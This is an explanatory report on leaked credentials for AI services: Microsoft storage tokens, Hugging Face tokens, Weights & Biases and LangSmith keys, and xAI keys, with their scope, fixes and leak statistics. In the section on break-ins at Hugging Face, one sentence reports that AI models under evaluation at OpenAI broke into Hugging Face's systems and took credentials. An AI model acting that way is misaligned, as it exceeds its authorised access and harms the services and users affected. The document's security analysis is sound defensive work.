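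The first token (ZDI-23-1527) was in a listing for WinGet, a Microsoft tool that installs programs by name. A listing is a short public file on GitHub with a download link and the installer's SHA-256 checksum, a code calculated from the installer's contents. After downloading an installer, WinGet checks it against this code, so a swapped installer would have set off a warning. Trend Micro cautions that some users might have continued anyway because they trusted the listing.

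The download button on PC Manager's own website used the second token (ZDI-23-1528). Browsers don't automatically compare a downloaded installer with a checksum, and Trend Micro considers this case the more serious of the two. Some releases of PC Manager also updated themselves by default, so a malicious installer could have reached computers whose owners had not downloaded anything new, though Trend Micro does not report testing this.

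The Zero Day Initiative rated the severity of the WinGet case 10.0, the highest possible score. That looks too high, because a 10.0 is meant for attacks that need no action from the user. Here, a user would have had to install the program and then, by Trend Micro's own account, ignore a warning.

Microsoft first replaced the over-permissive token with a read-only one. This small change removed the danger, since the public could still download the installer but could no longer replace it. Microsoft later sent people to its app store instead. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure US Accelarators Synapse SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment* (2023) and *Microsoft Azure SQL Managed Instance Documentation SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment* (2024) describe two more over-permissive Microsoft tokens that an attacker could have used to reach customers' machines.

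### Whether checksums or signatures would have exposed a swap

A checksum helps only if someone compares it with the file and the attacker can't change both. A digital signature is harder to get around. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures.

| Download | Check available | What would have happened to a swapped file |
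|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's research models | None that any source mentions | The user's script would probably have loaded it |
| PC Manager through WinGet | Checksum in the GitHub listing | WinGet would have warned the user |
| PC Manager from its website | Publisher's signature on the installer | The signature would have been missing, if anyone looked |

For the research models, the team could have listed a checksum for each file on GitHub and had its script reject any file that did not match. The token gave no access to GitHub, so an attacker could not have used it to change the list. A list in the storage account would not have helped, because the attacker could have replaced it along with the model. The GitHub list would also have caught altered weights, which safetensors and weights-only loading do not detect.

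The models now have public checksums. Hugging Face's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet18_l2_eps3.ckpt* gives one for the ResNet-18 file that Salman uploaded in July 2023. A user can confirm that a download matches his upload, but not that the upload matches the file from 2020. Nobody has said whether he uploaded copies kept elsewhere, which the token couldn't have been used to alter, or copies from the exposed account, in which case the checksum of any altered file would simply match the altered version.

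In the website case, Trend Micro found no signing certificates in the storage account, so the token would not have let an attacker sign a fake installer as Microsoft. Trend Micro warns that people might still have run an unsigned file, or one signed with someone else's stolen certificate, because it came from a Microsoft address. It does not say whether PC Manager's automatic updates checked signatures, which would have mattered more than whether users did.

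Python's documentation suggests signing pickled data with HMAC, the method that Azure uses for its tokens. That works between two programs with the same owner but not for a public release, because anyone who can check an HMAC has the secret key and can use it to sign other data. The research team would have needed a public-key signature and a safe place to keep the private key. Wiz found private keys in the workstation backups. If a researcher's signing key had been among them, a stranger with the token could have read it, signed an altered model with it and replaced the real model.

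## Hugging Face tokens found in public code in 2023

The Microsoft leak came from one token for one storage account. In November 2023, two months after Microsoft disclosed it, the security company Lasso searched public code for Hugging Face tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that some of them gave write access to the repositories of organisations whose models had been downloaded millions of times.

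### How Lasso searched and counted

Lasso used the ordinary public search functions of GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub displayed only the first 100 of about 2,400 matches, so the researchers split the search into many narrower ones. Hugging Face's search also returned strings that didn't quite match, which the researchers had to adjust for.

A string that looks like a token may be a deleted token or an invented example. To check, Lasso sent each string to Hugging Face's identity query, which looks up a token's owner. For a working token, the query returned the owner's username, email address and organisations, along with the token's permissions. A post on Hugging Face's forum, *Missing `roleInOrg` in `whoami-v2` response for OAuth-based tokens*, indicates that the query also returns the owner's role in each organisation.

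Lasso used the results to warn the tokens' owners. A thief can't tell from a token's string what it gives access to, but could use the same query to find the valuable ones.

Lasso's figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,681 | Working tokens found on GitHub and Hugging Face together |
| 723 | Organisations whose accounts the tokens reached |
| 655 | Users' tokens with write permission |
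| 77 | Tokens, out of those 655, with write permission on an organisation |
| 14 | Datasets open to writing, with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month |
| Over 10,000 | Private models that the tokens could read |

The other 578 tokens with write permission could presumably change only their owners' personal repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* mixes up the two groups and reports that 655 organisations' tokens could write, more than eight times the correct number. The tokens gave only read access to many of the 723 organisations, and Lasso doesn't say how many the 77 tokens could write to.

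Fourteen datasets is surprisingly few for 655 tokens, so Lasso probably counted only the popular ones. The 10,000 private models are harder to interpret because Lasso gives no breakdown, and a private model might be a company's unreleased product or a student's failed experiment. A few tokens could account for much of the total, since a single token leaked in 2025 gave access to about 1,000 private models. Lanyado puts "steal" in quotation marks when he gives the 10,000 figure, which suggests that Lasso counted the models it could have downloaded and did not download most of them.

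### How one researcher's token opened an organisation's models

An organisation on Hugging Face is a shared account under which a company or research group publishes its work. Members sign in with their own accounts, and their roles determine what they can do with the organisation's repositories, which hold its models and datasets. Lasso reported write access to three organisations with well-known language models: Meta, which publishes Llama 2; EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that made Pythia; and BigScience, an international research collaboration that made Bloom.

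At the time, a Hugging Face user could create a read token or a write token. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a read token covers every repository its owner can read, including the private repositories of any organisation the owner has joined. A write token also lets its holder change every repository the owner can change. As with a user delegation SAS, the holder can do only what both the token and its owner's role allow.

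Suppose a researcher has the write role in Meta's organisation. One weekend she trains a small model for fun and wants to upload it to her personal page. She makes a write token, pastes it into her upload script and later publishes the script on GitHub. The script never mentions Meta, but anyone who copies the token from it can replace the files of Llama 2. (Lasso has not described how any of the real tokens came to be public, so this example is invented.)

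Hugging Face checks the owner's rights each time someone uses a token, so the token's reach can change after the owner publishes it. If the researcher had made hers as a student, it would have given access to Meta's repositories from the day she joined the organisation, even if she had forgotten the script by then. Meta could also end the token's access to its repositories by removing her from the organisation, whereas removing the creator's role does not affect an account SAS.

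Meta's administrators could list their organisation's members, but Hugging Face did not yet let them list the members' tokens. Any member with the write role could expose the organisation's models through a token in a personal script. A collaboration that gives this role to many people, perhaps at different universities, is unlikely to be able to check all their scripts.

For these three organisations, write access mattered much more than read access. Pythia and Bloom were already public, and Meta gave Llama 2 to people who accepted its licence, so a thief would have gained little by copying the released models. But a thief who replaced them could have attacked everyone who downloaded the new versions, as anyone with Microsoft's token could have done with the image models.

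### What the "test" repository proved

To show what the token allowed, Lasso searched Meta's Llama organisation for a model called "test" and found none. It then created an empty repository with that name and found it by searching again. This proved that the token worked and could be used to create repositories in the organisation. That was already serious, because a stranger could have published a malicious model under Meta's name.

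The demonstration did not prove that Lasso could change Llama 2. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes a "contributor" role that lets a member create repositories and modify only those. A contributor's token could have created "test" without being able to modify any existing model. Contributor was one of Hugging Face's standard roles for organisations by August 2024, but it may not have been available at the time of the demonstration, nine months earlier. If it was not, only somebody with the write or administrator role could have created the repository.

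Lasso had better evidence than it showed, however, because the identity query would have returned the token owner's role. Lanyado, who was in a position to know, states that the tokens had read and write permission for the organisations of Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience. Changing a file in Llama 2 would have confirmed the write access, but it would have been reckless.

Lanyado uses "full access" to mean permission to read and write. On Hugging Face, members with the write role can create, rename and delete repositories and change the files in them. Adding members or changing their roles requires the administrator role, and Lasso does not report finding an administrator's token. Lanyado's phrase "control over an organization" is therefore too strong, although control over its published models would still be serious.

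Lasso also lists Google, Microsoft and VMware among the exposed companies. TechTarget reports that the tokens left all of them open to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something that other people install or build on. Lasso's only example for Microsoft is a private model that Lasso could read, and it gives no example for Google or VMware. Some of the 77 tokens may have given write access to those companies' repositories, but Lasso hasn't shown that any did.

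Lanyado's headline says the tokens left "millions" of users vulnerable. He bases this on the models' millions of downloads, but downloads can outnumber users because one automated job can download the same model every night.

A swapped file on Hugging Face would have been easier to trace than one in Microsoft's storage account, because the site keeps a history of changes to each repository. But the name on a change is poor evidence of who made it. Hugging Face warns in its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) that somebody with stolen credentials can put another person's name on a change. Authors can guard against this by signing their changes with a separate private key, which earns a "Verified" mark on the site. A thief with only the token couldn't produce that mark, but users would have to notice it was missing.

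Lasso sells security for AI systems. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using 'Hugging Face' AI Tools Put at Risk* calls it an AI cybersecurity startup, and Lanyado's report recommends buying a security product for AI code and ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. This commercial interest helps to explain words such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented". Hugging Face supported the central finding when it told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token Lasso detected. Outsiders have no such confirmation for the private models or the 14 datasets. Publishing a full list would have exposed the owners, so Lasso's reticence is reasonable.

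Lasso reports no sign that anyone else had used the tokens. Lasso itself did more with them than Trend Micro did with the PC Manager tokens, creating a repository in Meta's organisation and downloading a private Microsoft model.

### Retired organisation tokens that could still read

Access to the private Microsoft model came through a different kind of credential, an organisation token, which Hugging Face had once issued and which belonged to an organisation instead of to one of its members. By the time Lasso examined these tokens, Hugging Face had announced their retirement and changed its Python library to reject them at login.

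That check ran on the user's own computer, where anybody could edit it. Lasso made small changes to the library's login function and tried the organisation tokens it had found. Hugging Face's servers blocked write access but still allowed read access, and Lasso downloaded the model.

The companies that owned these tokens had good reason to believe they no longer worked, since Hugging Face had said so and its own software rejected them. A company that believed this would have seen no need to remove an old token from public code. But a bearer token works until the server rejects it, because anyone who finds it can send the request with different software.

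After Lasso reported that the tokens still worked for reading, Hugging Face disabled that access too. Six months later, the company said it had removed organisation tokens completely.

### Narrower tokens and controls for organisations

Hugging Face and Lasso disagreed about who was at fault. Hugging Face said that users had posted their tokens and advised them not to publish tokens on any code-hosting platform. Lanyado replied, in effect, that Hugging Face should have been looking for exposed tokens, as GitHub already did for its own. Hugging Face was right that users had posted the tokens, but some were on its own site. Because it kept a record of every token it had issued, it could have checked public files for them more easily than Lasso could. It had also given users no way to limit a write token to one repository.

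By August 2024, Hugging Face had introduced fine-grained tokens, which let users choose the repositories or organisations a token can access and what it can do there. The researcher with the hobby model could now make a token that can write to her own page but can't access Meta's models. Hugging Face recommends these tokens for production use and suggests a separate one for each machine or program, so that cancelling one doesn't affect the others.

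A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. With Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026), users can choose from ready-made sets of permissions, including "Full Access", and attach an organisation with one click. A researcher in a hurry could use this to create a token very like the old write token.

Organisations have new controls as well, if they pay for them. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes three settings for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans:

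- The default setting accepts members' read, write and fine-grained tokens.
- A stricter setting accepts only fine-grained tokens.
- The strictest setting also requires an administrator to approve each fine-grained token, except those that administrators make for themselves.

Administrators can also see a list of the tokens that have access to their organisation, including ones that nobody has used or replaced for a long time. Azure can't provide such a list for shared access signatures. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can permanently block a member's token from the organisation's repositories, but the token still works everywhere else its owner has access, including in other organisations.

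In June 2026, Hugging Face gave Enterprise customers service accounts to replace the old organisation tokens. According to the company's *Changelog*, these accounts can use only fine-grained tokens and belong to the organisation, so an automated job doesn't depend on one employee's rights. The same month, the company began to let automated build systems publish models without a stored token. The build system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a short-lived token, so programmers have no long-lived token to paste into their code.

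### What happens to a leaked token now

Hugging Face scans every change that users upload. According to its *Secrets Scanning*, it emails users when it finds a credential and confirms that it works, although they can turn these emails off. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, explains that Hugging Face automatically and immediately revokes any of its own tokens published in an Enterprise organisation's public repository. Other users get an email and have to act on it. Lanyado had recommended in 2023 that Hugging Face either revoke exposed tokens or notify their owners, and it now revokes some and notifies the owners of others.

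Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can now cancel it by submitting it to the company, even without any rights over the owner's account. Hugging Face then disables the token everywhere and emails the owner. It gives the same response whether or not the token existed, so nobody can use the cancellation request to test tokens. This precaution achieves little while people can still test tokens with the identity query.

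The cancellation request helps people who report leaks but can't reach a project's maintainers. Tenable (2025), a security company, found a token in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, a project for models that interpret images. The token put three Hugging Face organisations at risk. Tenable asked for a security contact in April 2025 and again in May, and eventually proposed a change to the project's code, hoping to get the maintainers' attention. In the meantime, it advised people to treat all three organisations' models as untrusted. A researcher in that position today could cancel the token before looking for the maintainers.

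Working tokens were still being exposed in 2026, when Ayrey, whose company makes the scanner that Hugging Face uses, found 787 live Hugging Face tokens in the site's public datasets. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation, which Lasso had not reported in 2023. The total doesn't show whether leaks have become rarer since 2023, because Lasso searched code and Ayrey searched datasets.

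Ayrey traced most of the tokens to their source. About 700 had leaked elsewhere, and dataset makers had copied them along with the surrounding text or code. Only 63 came from people who had published their own token in their repository. Someone who uploads a dataset containing a copied token usually doesn't own the token and can't replace it. Hugging Face could cancel such tokens, but that would break whatever the owners were using them for, which may be why it has moved cautiously.

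### Break-ins at Hugging Face

A token can be exposed even if its owner keeps it out of public code. Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small applications, lets users store tokens and passwords as "secrets", separately from the application's code, as security guides recommend. In May 2024, Hugging Face announced that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Spaces and might have obtained some of these secrets.

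Hugging Face revoked the tokens among those secrets and notified their owners. It also urged users to replace their keys and tokens, according to TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*, which reported that the number of people affected was unknown. Hugging Face could revoke only its own tokens, so users had to replace any keys for other companies' services that were among their applications' secrets.

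SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the notice also announced the removal of organisation tokens and a plan to retire the "classic" read and write tokens. In August 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's documentation still offered both classic kinds, and organisations still accepted them unless they had chosen a stricter setting.

In July 2026, AI models under evaluation at OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and took several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it advised users to replace their tokens.

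## Experiment-tracker keys and private models exposed in 2025

Companies that train models often use an experiment tracker to record how they trained them. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* and *Exposure Report* describe two searches of public code in 2025, and keys for the tracker Weights & Biases were among the most common finds in both. At one company, leaked credentials gave access to about 1,000 private models and to the training data for many private models.

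### What an experiment tracker holds

Training a model usually takes many attempts. A researcher might change the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step adjusts the model, and train again to see whether accuracy improves. After a few dozen attempts, it's hard to remember which settings produced which result. An experiment tracker saves the details of every attempt once she adds a few lines to her training script.

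Weights & Biases' *Experiments overview* describes how a training script usually starts a "run", the service's name for one attempt, and stores its settings. The script sends measurements during training and can upload the model at the end. Weights & Biases' *Artifacts overview* explains that a run can also store the dataset it used and the checkpoints it produced, with a version history for each. Downloading a stored dataset takes a few lines of Python.

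| Record | Example | What a stranger could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Learning rate, type of model | The recipe for the model |
| Metrics | Accuracy after each round of training | Which attempts worked and which failed |
| Logs | Text the script printed as it ran | Details of the model's design and the machines used |
| Datasets | Labelled photographs, customer messages | The training data itself |
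| Checkpoints | Weights saved during training | Working copies of the model |

Someone who copied only the finished model could run it. The other records would also show how the company made it and which ideas the company had tried and dropped.

How much a tracker holds depends on the team using it. Some teams may send only measurements, while others may keep their datasets in their own cloud storage and record only the location in the tracker. A leaked key might therefore expose a few graphs or every model the team has trained.

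### What a Weights & Biases key opens

Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys* lists three kinds of key as of 2026. The company's rules may have been different when people leaked the keys that Wiz found.

| Key | Owner | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A user | Every organisation the user belongs to |
| Team service account | A program | One team |
| Organisation service account | A program | All teams in one organisation |

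Weights & Biases explains that a service account's key can read and write in every project the account covers, except restricted projects, where an administrator has to add the account first.

A training script mainly sends data to the tracker, so an upload-only key would often be enough. Weights & Biases doesn't describe such a key. The key a script uses to record a new run can also download datasets and checkpoints from earlier runs.

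A personal key creates a further problem when its owner works in more than one place. For example, a doctoral student might work part-time for a start-up that, like her university, uses Weights & Biases. If she leaves her personal key in a file for a university course, anyone who finds the key can open the start-up's projects, even if the start-up has never seen the file.

Enterprise customers on the company's shared cloud service can prevent this with a setting that rejects personal keys and accepts only keys made for their organisation. An administrator has to send a command to turn it on because it isn't in the ordinary web interface. Programs can also authenticate through the customer's own sign-in system instead of using a key.

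Weights & Biases doesn't mention a way to set an expiry date for a key, and it warns that an exposed key stays valid until somebody deletes it, which disables it immediately. An organisation's administrators can see who owns each key, when the owner created it and when someone last used it. The date of last use could help them spot an abandoned key, but they can't tell from it whether the owner or a thief last used the key.

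Write access poses the same danger as it did in the Microsoft leak. Scripts often load the latest version of a dataset or checkpoint from the tracker, so a stranger could upload a new version that a team member's script would then load. Neither of Wiz's studies reports that anyone did this.

Bugs in the service can give a key more access than intended. Weights & Biases' *Supported W&B Server releases* records that in May 2026 the company fixed a critical bug in its server software that had exposed stored files to unauthorised users. The same update fixed a bug that let any member with more than viewing rights become an administrator of the organisation. Before the fix, an outsider with such a member's key might have been able to do the same.

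### Wiz's scan of public repositories

In what it called a month-long "side quest", Wiz scanned thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of credentials that it confirmed were valid. Wiz did not target AI projects, but three or four of the five most common types of credential were related to AI services. Wiz gives the number as four in its summary and three in the body of its report.

This may be partly because other kinds of leaked key get cancelled sooner. GitHub notifies many companies when it finds one of their keys in public code, and some cancel the key automatically. A cancelled key would not appear in a count of valid credentials, so Wiz's ranking reflects both how often people leak each kind of key and how often the leaked keys remain valid.

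Weights & Biases keys were easy to miss. GitHub added a detector for them only in autumn 2025, according to its *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025). A scanner can recognise a Hugging Face token by its "hf_" prefix, but GitGuardian's *Weights & Biases API Key* lists the Weights & Biases key as having no fixed prefix, which makes it harder to distinguish from other random strings. GitGuardian finds about 13.5 of these keys per million commits (saved changes to code).

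Since March 2026, GitHub has by default blocked uploads that contain a Weights & Biases key wherever secret scanning is on, including in free public repositories (GitHub, *Secret scanning pattern updates*, 2026). This should reduce new leaks, but it doesn't remove keys already published.

#### Notebooks

Notebooks, which combine code, its output and written notes, contained more leaked credentials than any other type of file. The most common were for Hugging Face, followed by Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models) and Weights & Biases.

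Some people type a key into the code or leave one in a comment, but Wiz also shows how a careful researcher can leak one. She keeps her key in a separate private file and has the notebook load it from there. When something fails, she prints her settings to check them, and the notebook saves the output, including the key. If she later publishes the notebook on GitHub, she publishes the key too. Some diagnostic commands also print keys, which is even easier to overlook because the researcher never asked to see one.

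Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes, lets people list files to leave out. The list can exclude a whole notebook, but it can't exclude only the printed results, so the researcher has to remember to clear them or use a tool that does it.

Weights & Biases suggests service accounts for uses such as shared notebooks. It also tells users to keep keys out of Git and pass them to programs through environment variables, settings that a program reads from the computer it runs on. This is good advice, but printing those variables can still expose the keys.

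Weights & Biases keys were the most common credential in YAML files and shell scripts. Researchers often store a training run's settings in YAML files and start the run with shell scripts, so these are natural places to put a tracker key.

#### Employees' personal repositories

About a third of the credentials belonged to personal projects. Wiz says the rest were divided equally among companies, company employees, start-ups, open-source projects and university research, which would give each group about 13%. The first three groups together make up the 40% that Wiz says could have a real impact on companies.

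Of the credentials that could affect a company, 56% were in its employees' personal repositories. Employees accounted for only one-third of those three groups, so Wiz must also have found some of the companies' and start-ups' credentials in personal repositories. Wiz doesn't explain how the two sets of figures are related.

The finding matters because a company normally scans its own repositories. An employee who tries out a work project at home, or publishes a notebook to help with a job application, can leak a company credential somewhere the employer does not scan and has no right to delete anything. The employer can still cancel the key if it learns of the leak.

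These percentages describe only the credentials Wiz collected. Wiz won't fully disclose how it chose its targets, but says that looking at development activity worked much better than looking at popular repositories. A search designed to find leaks will find more of them than a random sample would. Wiz found exposed credentials at about 20% of the organisations it checked, but it says it "did not perform a systematic study" and gives no overall rate for companies.

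Wiz says existing scanners can't keep up with new kinds of AI key, and then promotes its own scanner, which it says now detects most of the kinds they miss. GitHub's updates support its criticism of existing scanners for Weights & Biases keys.

### The Forbes AI 50

Wiz's other study looked at the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It left out the few with no presence on GitHub and found at least one verified leak at 65% of the rest. Wiz doesn't say how many companies remained, but the number with leaks is probably about 30.

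Wiz took its targets from the AI 50, a list compiled by somebody else, which removes most of the doubt about how it chose them. But the difference between the 65% here and the 20% from the repository scan doesn't show that leaks were becoming more common. The companies were different, and Wiz searched much more thoroughly for the AI 50, including old versions of files, deleted forks and the public repositories of employees and contributors.

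A company counted towards the 65% if it had leaked at least one credential, whatever that credential gave access to. Wiz says only that some of the leaks could have exposed private models, training data or details of how a company was organised. It also says the companies with leaks were worth over $400 billion in total, but their value doesn't show how serious the leaks were.

Wiz found a leaked credential at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. It found none at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks the second company probably manages its credentials well, which is reasonable, but the search may also have missed something.

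#### The company with about 1,000 exposed models

The most serious case, which Wiz's report describes in two sentences, involved a company that Wiz doesn't have permission to name. A Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models. Wiz also found several Weights & Biases keys belonging to employees, which exposed the training data for "many private models".

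Someone with both kinds of credential might have been able to take a model from Hugging Face and its training data from the tracker. But Wiz doesn't say whether the training data was for the models the token gave access to, or whether the token allowed someone to change those models or only read them. Whether the models could be changed matters a great deal to anyone at the company who downloads them.

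The number of models, like Lasso's count of private models, is weak evidence of their value, though a thief would have needed only the company's best one.

Outsiders can't check the case because the company is anonymous. It is still believable, because two years earlier Lasso had found Hugging Face tokens that could read private models, and Wiz describes the case briefly and without much drama.

Wiz reports no theft of the training data, though its statement that the keys "leaked" the data might suggest one. Wiz would be in a poor position to detect a theft, but the company whose keys were exposed might have been able to check, depending on its records. Weights & Biases says that, in the versions of its product that customers run on their own or dedicated servers, audit logs began to include information about keys only in June 2026. A customer using one of those versions in 2025 could have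 had trouble telling what someone had done with a particular key.

### Why deleting a fork does not remove a token

A fork is a user's own copy of someone else's repository. People make forks to try out changes, and often delete them afterwards. Deleting a fork removes its page from the user's account, so whoever deleted the fork containing the Hugging Face token could easily have assumed the token was gone.

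A token deleted from a file stays in the Git repository because Git saves a snapshot of the project each time a programmer commits a change, and keeps the earlier snapshots. Suppose a researcher commits a file with her token in it, then deletes that line in a second commit. The current version of the file no longer contains the token, but anyone can open the first commit and read it there.

GitHub also links a repository and all its forks in a single network, and warns that a deleted fork's code can remain accessible to the rest of that network. The original repository may belong to someone who doesn't know that a stranger's token is accessible through it.

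Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, checked three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working keys in deleted forks. Users seemed to have copied a repository, typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the copy. Three repositories are too few to show how common this is, and Leon works for a company that makes a secret scanner. But he reports that GitHub confirmed it intentionally leaves data from deleted forks accessible, so the only dispute is whether users understand this. He is surely right that most people expect deleted data to be gone.

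Programmers can rewrite a repository's history to take a token out of the old commits. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains why this often fails:

- Other people's forks and downloaded copies still contain the old commits.
- GitHub may keep the old commits in cached pages and in pull requests, which are proposals to change the code.
- A colleague with an old copy can upload the token again by accident.

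Rewriting the history can draw attention to the token, because a colleague with an old copy can compare the two versions and see what was removed. GitHub therefore advises revoking the credential first and says this may be enough, since a revoked token no longer works even if copies of it remain.

Unlike Hugging Face, Weights & Biases describes no way for a stranger to cancel a key they find. It tells owners to delete an exposed key and contact its support staff, so an outsider has to reach the owner, which can be difficult. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to report leaks to the AI 50 companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply. Wiz presents the unnamed company as one of the better cases, where someone acknowledged the report and dealt with it promptly.

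### The LangSmith keys

A leaked key can also expose an AI company without giving access to any models. LangChain, one of the AI 50 companies, makes software for building applications on language models. Developers use its observability platform, LangSmith, to see what an application did at each step, for instance to find out why a customer-service chatbot gave a wrong answer.

Wiz found several LangSmith keys belonging to LangChain in program files, notebooks and configuration files. Some had permission to read and manage LangChain's whole organisation on LangSmith. Wiz says they gave access to the observability platform and a list of the organisation's members, and that LangChain fixed the leak promptly.

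The harm differed from the loss of 1,000 models, but it wasn't necessarily minor. LangSmith records can include users' inputs to an application and its responses, along with a company's prompts and test datasets. Wiz doesn't say what LangChain's own records contained. The member list could also help an attacker choose whom to deceive or whose personal repositories to search. This matters more if over half of a company's leaked credentials are in those repositories.

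LangChain now offers a LangSmith user role and some keys that can't list an organisation's members. It also offers a key that lets an application send records to LangSmith but not read existing ones. A stranger who found that key in a notebook could add false records but couldn't see anyone's conversations. LangSmith keys can also have an expiry date, although LangChain still lets users choose "never" for the broader ones.

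## How long leaked tokens keep working

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's automated scanner found a working key for xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, in a public GitHub repository and emailed a warning to the person who had uploaded it. Journalist Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), reported that the key still worked on 30 April. The scanner had found the leak quickly, so almost all of the time the key was exposed came after the warning.

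### Sixty days with the xAI key

The repository belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff. The key was in a ".env" file, which programmers use for settings and passwords and normally leave out of published code. GitGuardian says the uploader's email address ended in x.ai, but nobody at GitGuardian looked into it at the time, and the automated warning was one of hundreds. Nobody has said whether the employee read the warning.

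Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, later found the key himself and wrote about it on LinkedIn, tagging GitGuardian. GitGuardian confirmed that the key still worked and then spent several hours looking for someone at xAI to tell, because the company's website lacked the standard file that lists a security contact.

GitGuardian emailed xAI at 11 a.m. on 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through xAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. A few hours later, the repository disappeared and the key stopped working, though nobody told GitGuardian. This was probably early on 1 May, 60 days after the first warning.

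GitGuardian calls xAI's reply bad practice, and it was unhelpful of xAI to ask for the same report twice. But xAI acted less than a day after GitGuardian wrote to the company. In the 59 days before that, GitGuardian had warned only one employee, though it already had the x.ai address and could have contacted xAI in March.

### Using a model without copying it

GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (a fine-tuned model has had further training on particular data). They included "grok-2.5V", which was unreleased, and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI seemed to have trained some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies. In its own account, GitGuardian is more cautious, saying it can only speculate about the training data.

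The key let people send questions to these models and get answers, but the weights stayed on xAI's servers. A stranger might have extracted confidential information from a model this way, but could no longer query it once xAI revoked the key. By contrast, someone who downloads a private checkpoint with a leaked Hugging Face token can keep running it after the token stops working.

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could also try to "tweak" a model or plant code in the supply chain. No published evidence shows that this key allowed anyone to change a model.

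It is unknown whether anyone else used the key. xAI could probably have checked, since it offers a tool for monitoring each key's use, according to GitGuardian's *X AI API Key*. xAI did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

### The second xAI key

In a second article, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had published another xAI key on 13 July. The key was in a script called "agent.py" and gave access to at least 52 models, including a version of Grok 4 created four days earlier. GitGuardian was again the first to flag it.

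The repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article came out on 14 July. CPO Magazine also reports that it was working the day after the upload. Neither article says when the key stopped working. The warning evidently got through, but somebody removed the public copy without cancelling the key.

KrebsOnSecurity's second article describes the person behind the earlier leak as a DOGE employee too, while the first mentions only a job at xAI. The person may have had both jobs, but neither article explains the difference.

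GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) shows that GitHub added xAI keys to push protection in August, after both leaks. Push protection blocks uploads of code containing a credential GitHub recognises. GitHub already had a detector for xAI keys by then, but no source shows whether GitHub had reported either key to xAI.

### GitGuardian's counts for 2025

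GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. "Secrets" here means credentials of every kind, including passwords and private cryptographic keys. GitGuardian found them among 1.94 billion commits, or roughly 15 secrets per 1,000 commits. The total rose because people made 43% more commits, while the rate per commit fell by about 6%.

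Credentials for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the total, or about 4.5%, and their number rose by 81%. Some of that rise may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. It reprocessed its older data to remove false positives consistently, but it doesn't say whether it also searched that data with every new detector.

GitGuardian also says AI services accounted for 3.4% of the secrets it could match to a particular service. That would be only about 540,000, which is hard to reconcile with the previous figure, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the gap.

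GitGuardian counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys in 2025, about as many as in the previous year. The number of commits grew so much that the rate per commit must have fallen by around 30%. Lasso found 1,681 tokens in 2023, but it counted only tokens that still worked, so the two totals aren't comparable. GitGuardian counts credentials with a distinctive format without checking that they work, and Hugging Face tokens are probably in that group because they start with "hf_".

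GitGuardian has published two growth rates for Weights & Biases keys, 114% in its report and 200% in a later post on its blog. The report's figure is the better one, because the blog post probably confuses growth with the ratio between the two years. A rise of 114% makes the new count 214% of the old one, which rounds to 200%. The same mistake would explain why the report's 657% for keys to the search service Perplexity becomes 750% in the blog post, and why its 108% for LangChain becomes "~200%".

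### Credentials from 2022 that still worked in 2026

GitGuardian also retests credentials from old leaks. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. These figures cover all kinds of service, and GitGuardian doesn't give a separate figure for AI or say how many credentials it tested.

One of the report's headings wrongly applies the 64% to all "secrets leaked in 2022", but GitGuardian retested only those it had confirmed as valid. GitGuardian is unlikely to have confirmed a key that a company cancelled within seconds, so the sample probably leaves out such keys. The 64% is best read as the survival rate of credentials that nobody cancelled straight away.

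A GitGuardian chart shows that 66% of credentials leaked in 2023 still work, as do 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025. Owners cancelled nearly a quarter of the 2025 group within about a year, but the cancelled share is not much higher for the older groups, so an owner who doesn't act early seems unlikely to act at all.

GitGuardian says leaked tokens keep working because a credential copied into many places is hard to replace, so many teams do nothing for fear of breaking something.

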